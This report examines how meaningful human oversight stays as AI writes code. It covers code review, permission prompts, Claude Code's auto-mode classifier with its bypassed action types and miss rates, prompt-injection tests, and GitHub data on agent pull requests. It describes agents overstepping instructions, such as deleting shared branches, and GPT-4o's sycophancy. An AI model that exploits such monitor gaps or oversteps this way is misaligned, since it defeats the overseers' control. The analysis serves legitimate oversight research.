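# How far human oversight stays meaningful when AI systems produce code and research

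## What review and approval are meant to do

Human oversight of AI work means that people understand what an AI system is producing well enough to judge it, and use that understanding to change or stop it. In software and AI research, much of this oversight happens at a few fixed points where a person reviews a piece of work and either approves it or holds it back. Engineers designed these points for colleagues who worked at human speed, but AI systems now do much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that AI systems write more than 90% of the code that enters the codebase at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

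Review means examining a piece of work for faults before accepting it. Approval is the decision to let the work go ahead, and a person can give it without properly reviewing the work.

### How a software change reaches users

Suppose a customer reports that an online calendar shows the wrong time after the clocks change. Someone on the team decides the fault is worth fixing and requests a change. A programmer writes the fix or passes the request to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps without a person dictating each one. The programmer or agent also writes tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer, then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that awaits review. If the reviewer approves, the team merges the change into the codebase and later releases the new version to users.

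Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) described Google's version of this process in *Modern Code Review*, using the logs of nine million changes. The author of a change first looks at the results of automatic analysis tools, then sends the change to one or more reviewers, who compare the old and new code and comment on particular lines. The author answers or revises, and the reviewer finally marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Automatic checks, including tests, also run before the change goes in, and a developer can proceed despite a failure only by explicitly overriding it. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish.

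People decide whether to request a code change, submit it, approve it and release it. A coding agent can write and test the change while people still make all four decisions.

### How a change to a model reaches users

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research on improving an AI model into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An idea that does well in experiments can go into a training run, which adjusts the numbers that make up the model. Evaluations then measure how the new model behaves, and someone decides whether to release it.

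OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change from beginning to end. The company wanted GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback. During one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and several others had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI combined them into one candidate model. The candidate then went through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users.

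OpenAI's model update scored well and trial users liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based on those impressions alone, and it chose to launch. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. The new model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. On 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

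Here too, people decide which idea to pursue, whether to pay for a large training run, and whether to release or withdraw the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development and deployment plans that follow from it. Pistillo and colleagues track how far companies have handed AI agents each of three tasks: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. They find that companies have handed over decision-making the least, and that senior staff still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

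A code reviewer can read the change, but nobody can read a change to a model's weights in that way, so the people approving it rely on measurements and on time spent using the finished product. OpenAI's launch process had no measurement for sycophancy.

### What a review is for

The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in the early 2010s for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they sorted by hand concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small slips in logic. Twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. Bacchelli and Bird trace the mismatch to the difficulty of understanding someone else's change, which reviewers named as their main challenge. Finding defects demanded more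 understanding than any other purpose of review.

A change can also be free of faults and still be a mistake, because it solves the wrong problem or adds something nobody needs. Tests usually check whether code does what its author intended, so the reviewer has to judge whether the change should be made at all. This seems to be taking more of the reviewer's effort. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely used. 56% said they spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem than they did before AI-assisted coding, and 15% disagreed.

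Review also spreads knowledge of the system. The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to make programmers write code that others could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary, and review also meant that more than one person would know each part of the codebase. This knowledge helps reviewers find faults. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of the programmers said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. A team that stops reading its code therefore gets worse at reviewing it later. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also identifies this loop in programmers' online discussions.

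Finally, review establishes who is responsible for the work. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes it as a way to distribute responsibility within a team, and notes that tools can take over some of the evaluation but none of the responsibility. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the practice of four prominent programmers who work with coding agents, and all four hold the human responsible for the outcome. Yet one practitioner it quotes admits to no longer reading most of the code, so a person can remain responsible for code they haven't read.

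### Oversight and the oversight gap

Code review is one form of oversight. Chan and colleagues say that someone has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the results they want. By this definition, oversight is limited for an engineer who understands what is going wrong in a training run but has no authority to halt it, and for an executive who can halt the run but couldn't explain why anyone should.

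They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much the organisation could provide, given its people's expertise, time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. Capacity is not directly part of the calculation because a company may have skilled reviewers but not use them, either to save money or through negligence.

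Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets. If AI systems take over routine coding and experiments, researchers have more time for checking. AI agents leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. And if AI systems eventually make fewer errors than humans, their work will need less oversight.

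AI systems may make more errors than people, or errors that are harder to spot, and their results may rest on ideas that reviewers cannot follow. AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, all of which may need review. A company may employ fewer researchers as a result, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work by hand. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, since the next model may be a bigger advance than the last.

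Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which set of effects is larger, but they propose metrics for finding out. Some of the benefits also depend on choices that a company may not make. It can use the hours that automation frees up to check work or to build more capable models, which increases the demand for oversight.

### The arithmetic of review time

The volume of changes limits how long reviewers can spend on each one. A hypothetical team that produces 100 changes a week and has 50 hours to review them can spend an average of 30 minutes on each. That is not far from real practice. At Google in the mid-2010s, developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on review and reviewed a median of four changes, which works out very roughly to 40 minutes per change.

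Now coding agents raise the team's output eightfold, to 800 changes a week, while the review hours stay the same:

50 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 800 changes = 3.75 minutes per change

To go on giving each change half an hour, the team would need 400 hours of review a week.

The loss may be more than proportional to the cut in review time, because reviewers spend much of a review working out what the change is for. If that takes 20 of the original 30 minutes, a reviewer with under four minutes runs out of time before looking for faults.

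With its review hours fixed, the team has five options, which it can mix:

- It can keep to 30 minutes and let the other changes wait. The queue then grows by 700 a week, and after four weeks it holds more than six months of reviewing.
- It can review everything in less depth.
- It can review 100 changes properly and merge the other 700 unread.
- It can produce less, and so give up much of the speed that it wanted from the agents.
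- It can hand part of the checking to something else, such as automated tests or an AI reviewer, and keep human attention for the riskiest changes.

Only the last option offers both speed and scrutiny, and it works only if the substitute catches the faults a careful person would catch.

Developers' reports suggest that shallower review is already common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, where the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Shallower review is also the option that outsiders are least likely to notice. Everyone waiting in a queue can see it, but an overloaded institution can keep approving at its usual rate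 after real examination has stopped, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that it still appears to function from the outside.

### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight is effective if it catches a useful share of the faults that matter and can stop them, and nominal if it is part of the procedure but would rarely change the outcome. The way to tell which it is is to ask how likely the reviewer would be to stop the work if it were bad.

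The probability that review stops a serious fault depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice it and how likely the reviewer's objection is to lead to a stop. A reviewer who spots 80% of serious faults but gets only half of those objections accepted stops 40% of them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" and says reviewers may lack time, evidence or authority. They need time and evidence to notice a problem, and authority to act on it. OpenAI's expert testers had at least some sense of the problem with GPT-4o, but the launch went ahead anyway. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

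Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from being asked to approve many mostly harmless things, and it makes reviewers less likely to notice problems. Someone who has clicked "allow" two hundred times today may well click it again without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that such repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving, and not necessarily growing trust.

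Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, and it can affect even a well-rested person making a single decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, describes two errors that psychologists distinguish: people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, or they follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to remain aware of this tendency, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but awareness does not give them more time to review.

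The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether oversight is nominal, because nearly all the work may be good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are bad. A careful reviewer who rejects 16 of the bad changes and none of the good ones approves 98.4% of the total. A careless reviewer who rejects 16 changes at random also approves 98.4%, but on average stops fewer than one bad change. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%, only 1.6 percentage points higher than the careful reviewer's.

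A rising approval rate can mean that reviewers are checking less carefully or that the work has improved. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests to open-source projects. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But they had no direct measure of code quality. They concede that approving more of the agents' work was reasonable if the agents had improved, and better code would also attract fewer comments.

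According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a person who never overrules a machine known to make errors, over a long run of work, is not reviewing. This is the only case in which an approval rate is conclusive. If a reviewer sometimes rejects work, assessing the review requires knowing which pieces of work were bad and how many of those the reviewer stopped.

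## Approving a coding agent's commands one by one

A coding agent reads files, edits them, fetches web pages and runs commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Most of these actions are harmless, but one wrong command can publish a password or delete data that a company's customers depend on. Pull request review comes too late to prevent this, because it begins after the agent has finished. Companies that make coding agents have therefore had them ask the user for permission before acting.

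### How permission prompts work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When asked to fix a failing test, it might ask once before running the test, again before editing the code, and a third time before rerunning the test. Each time, the user could approve the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar commands. Users could also write allow rules, which let certain commands run without a prompt.

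To approve a command sensibly, the user has to know what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. Its survey of 290 reports of agents mishandling files found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both).

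*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so even a full explanation of a command is sometimes not enough. For example, uploading report.csv is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it an hour earlier.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Because most commands are safe, users' settings are better evidence than the approval rate that many have stopped deciding case by case. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that permit any shell command and another 43% for rules that permit any script in Python or a similar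 language, which is nearly as broad because a script can run shell commands. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using a fast tool. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many try to save their attention for actions that could do damage.

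### How auto mode replaces the prompts

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides which actions to allow or block in place of the user. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and has since extended the default to every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads skip the classifier because they carry little risk. Edits inside the project folder skip it because users can inspect and undo them through version control, which records every change to the code. Actions covered by narrow allow rules also skip it, but auto mode suspends broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

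The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

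The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve something, and hostile instructions on a web page cannot reach it directly. It judges whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise deleting the copies of those branches on a shared server. By default, the classifier also blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and transfers of sensitive data to outside addresses.

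When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Once the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes, according to Anthropic's documentation. So the fallback brings in a person only for actions that the classifier has already blocked. If the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous command, the command runs before anyone has looked at it.

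### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because the swap changed only what the tester saw.

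The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

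| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company had both a person and the classifier check every command, and stopped anything that either one rejected. It would stop 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The catch rate would be 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for a person alone, but including the person would mean a prompt for every command.

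Two checks are independent if their mistakes do not tend to fall on the same items. If these two had been independent, people would have caught about 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed:

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16 commands

The testers caught 6 of the commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. They therefore did worse on the commands where a human check could have added protection. A likely reason is that some commands look innocent to any person or model that sees only the command. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large in 1,053 separate trials. But Anthropic does not state how many different commands the study used, and if many testers saw the same few, one or two unusual commands could account for much of the gap.

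The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If a person could overrule every block, and behaved as these testers did, only the 137 commands that both the testers and the classifier rejected would stay blocked. That is 13% of the total, slightly worse than having no classifier. Auto mode's fallback lets the user do this after repeated blocks. Its users would probably do better than the testers, because a prompt that appears after three blocks in a row is a warning the testers didn't have.

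The six extra catches also don't measure what people could add in a better arrangement. The testers had to check every command, including hundreds that the classifier handled correctly, and many were already tired of prompts when the dangerous one appeared. Someone who saw only a handful of difficult cases, with an explanation of each, might catch far more than 5% of the classifier's misses, but the study did not test this.

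### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published it in the article announcing the new default. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and the same article reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This commercial interest makes the choices behind the counts important, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The article gives no figure for how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the testers' sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier 0.4% figure suggests that this classifier is far more selective, although it comes from a different test.

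Results also depend on which dangerous commands are tested. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a computing cluster where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%). Fifty-one of these were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never checks. The classifier checked the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked nearly a third of the safe actions it checked.

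Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested a version from early 2026, with an older model. Even so, their results suggest that the 89% applies to obviously dangerous commands, and that the classifier may do much worse when a command is dangerous only because it acts on a target the user didn't intend.

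Other outside tests were more favourable. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Prompt injection is a different threat, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

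The testers' situation could bias the human result in either direction. They had nothing to lose because the project was not theirs, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study gives only a group average. It cannot show whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. The difference matters to a company because it could assign important approvals to reliably careful people.

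The fall from 17% to 5% needs similar caution because Anthropic does not report randomizing whether the dangerous prompt appeared early or late. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The session was short, and more than a third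 of the actions were unauthorised, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The study differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one of them, but the 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a more serious weakness, which is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%. But Anthropic advises people to check sensitive work by hand, and those who follow that advice use manual mode for their most dangerous tasks. Some of the difference may therefore come from the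 tasks, and only a trial that assigned the mode at random could show how much.

### The case for keeping some prompts

The strongest argument for prompts comes from Anthropic itself. In March, it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, because it replaces that person's judgement with a classifier that sometimes errs. The August study shows that few people review this carefully over a long session, but it doesn't rule out that some can, or that they should when a mistake would do serious harm. Even by Anthropic's figures, the classifier lets through 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

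Prompts also keep the developer aware of what the agent is doing. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* found it hard to understand what an agent had done when only the final result was visible. Yet people can follow an agent without approving each step, and 69.2% of the survey's respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's usage data as suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often.

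The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool secretly steals data. A tired user would probably approve that command as well. The example supports Willison's case for limiting what the agent can reach. A sandbox does this by confining the agent to certain files and network addresses, so that actions inside those limits need no approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

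Fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue. In a thought experiment in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a system that asks the user five times protects better than one that asks hundreds of times. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests the same.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers already do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches live systems and checks each command by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when Claude comments on colleagues' pull requests. Both examples come from Anthropic's marketing, but they illustrate a sensible division of labour.

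Instead of relying on memory to switch modes, users can write "ask" rules, which force a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode, and "deny" rules, which block commands outright. These rules are safer than telling the agent in conversation not to deploy anything. The classifier enforces such instructions, but Anthropic warns that they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

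### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also read the code and present a plan before it changes anything. The user can approve the plan, edit it or ask for another. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users who approve nearly every command are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when it presents a plan.

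Approving one plan can replace dozens of separate decisions, so the user has more time to consider it and less chance to start approving out of habit. A plan also gives context that a command lacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and single commands among the least. Users can also judge a plan by what they wanted done. Developers may not know whether a command that overwrites a shared branch will destroy a colleague's work, but they know whether they wanted the login page redesigned. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of respondents said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task, and fit is much easier to judge from a plan than from one line of shell code.

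These explanations are plausible, but the two rejection rates are not enough to confirm them. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to refine it, since the button reads "No, keep planning" and a user may press it just to change one detail. Nobody has planted faults in plans to measure how many of them people catch, as Anthropic did with commands.

Asking people to decide earlier does not improve oversight by itself. Yan had another group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for whole categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions that came up. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that was only asked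 to approve each action. A category like "spending money" is too broad to settle in advance, unlike a plan, which covers specific steps in one task.

A good plan can still lead to a bad command. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A careful reader could have approved a plan to "remove branches no longer in use", because the danger became clear only when the agent chose which branches to delete. Claude Code's approval screen lets the user accept a plan and continue in auto mode, so the user judges the aim and the classifier checks the commands.

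## Reviewing AI-written pull requests

A coding agent's finished work usually reaches the rest of the team as a pull request. The reviewer sees the whole change at once and can spend longer on it than on a permission prompt. But reviewers are used to human authors, who can answer questions about their code.

### How an AI author changes the job

The most obvious change is that reviewers have more code to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to deal with those lines. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. In the survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones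 became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

It is less clear whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites some studies that found they were, and others that found they were smaller and more focused.

The same paper describes in detail how AI authorship affects reviewers. Its researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, mostly by programmers, and analysed a random sample of 3,100 that discussed code review in 2025 and 2026. From these they drew a causal map of 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, joined by 67 links. Most paths on the map run through the reviewer's attention and skill.

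A heavier review load makes reviewers skim, and after weeks of it they become less willing to review carefully. A team can move hours from coding to reviewing, but agents can easily produce enough code to fill them. Programmers who prefer writing code to reading it may also lose motivation.

Reviewers also pay less attention to polished code. In a colleague's work, clumsy names or a muddled structure can indicate that the author was unsure. AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional even where it is wrong, so reviewers who take neatness as a sign of competence approve it faster. Reviewers who expect hidden faults read more slowly and find more of them. Programmers report becoming more sceptical after seeing an agent give different answers to the same request.

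The third difference is that no human author worked out why the code is written as it is. Suppose an agent fixes the calendar fault from the first section and also removes a check on time zones. A colleague who made the same change could explain that another part of the program already does that check. With an agent, the reviewer may know only that someone asked for the calendar to show the right time. Working out whether the removal was deliberate takes time, and even a careful reviewer may have no reliable account of what the code was meant to do. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding a change was already the main difficulty when people wrote the code.

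These explanations are plausible, but they rest on what programmers say in public. Such opinions are good evidence of how people think review works and where they disagree, but they can't show how often reviewers miss faults or how strong any of the 67 links is. The sample over-represents early adopters and includes companies that sell review tools. Programmers also repeat one another, so the 3,100 documents are not all independent observations. An AI model did the first round of sorting, and AI may have written some of the posts. The researchers present the map as a theory for others to test, and three of its links have no agreed direction, including the link between automated review and code quality.

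### How developers say they check the code

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked users of coding agents what they do in practice. They recruited participants in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were duplicates, failed attention checks or were completed too quickly to be careful.

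Among these 203 developers, 63% said they compare an agent's code with the requirements, 56% inspect the changed lines and 53% try to understand the approach behind the change. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). The figure for other developers is low partly because about a third of the respondents were freelancers or worked independently, but it also suggests that the person who asked for the code is often its main reader.

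Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. Fifty-five percent said large changes or changes across many files make reviewing agents' code hard, and 51% said it is hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge.

The survey also compared how closely developers check code with how closely they check an agent's actions, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. Of the 202 respondents, 105 said they carefully review most or all of the code. Among those 105, 61% often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other respondents, the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom checked actions no more closely than other developers did, and often less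 closely.

Careful code review cannot make up for this, because an action such as sending out a password may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though they do not claim that awareness causes carelessness.

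Developers who habitually inspect the changed lines were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without checking them closely. This may be simply because they are careful people.

Reviewers also say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. Rahman and colleagues asked whether people would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% would accept a human's version and 19.7% an AI's. The gap was smaller for low-risk cleanup (86.2% against 73.6%) and for security-sensitive code, which few would accept from anyone without an explanation (8.4% against 5.4%). Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned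 a human explanation.

Neither survey drew a representative sample, and people may describe their reviewing as more careful than it is.

### What public repositories show

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, which records who comments on a pull request and what happens to it. Much of the research on agents on GitHub uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests written by coding agents. Its most studied part covers projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), this part contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects.

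Maintainers rejected 4,274 (39%) of the 11,048 closed agentic pull requests covered by *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), all from projects with at least 500 stars. Earlier studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and large ones less often than small ones. Other research has found higher acceptance for some agents.

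However, a rejection does not prove that anyone found a fault. In one of those earlier studies, most rejections came from duplicates, failed builds or tests, and reviewers who abandoned the pull request. Another found that maintainers close most rejected pull requests without commenting on any line of code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted how many pull requests had a recorded review and whether a person took part. Their main result sounds alarming: 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and only 16% had any from a human. But the picture changes in projects where the researchers could compare agents' pull requests with people's:

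| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, a person reviewed about 30% of pull requests, whether a person or an AI wrote them. So the alarming result is due more to the kind of project than to AI authorship. Many projects outside the comparison seem to do little formal review.

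On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, reviewed pull requests had an average of about 0.6 human comments when an agent was the author and 1.1 when a person was. These counts still include comments that say only "looks good to me", so they are a generous measure of scrutiny.

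GitHub's records can understate or overstate human review. Someone who works alone may read every line and merge it without leaving a comment, while someone else may click "approve" without reading. The measured share also depends on how a study defines review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* also draws on AIDev, but it classes 89% of its 11,048 pull requests as human-reviewed and only the 1,249 with no human comment (11%) as not. Its projects are more popular and it excludes pull requests that are still open, but much of the gap from Duma's 16% probably comes from counting any human comment as review.

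AIDev is also a snapshot from 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* follows a different sample over time. In that sample, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written pull requests. The paper contrasts this with Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience. Both findings can be true, because more pull requests may be getting a human review while each review becomes more cursory.

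In the same analysis, the person who set the agent its task was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that person counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author. Both views have some merit, because someone who did not write the code may notice faults in it but is poorly placed to notice that the goal they chose was wrong.

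### What AI reviewers catch

AI systems now do much of the reviewing as well. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. Some programmers argue that human review is no longer necessary.

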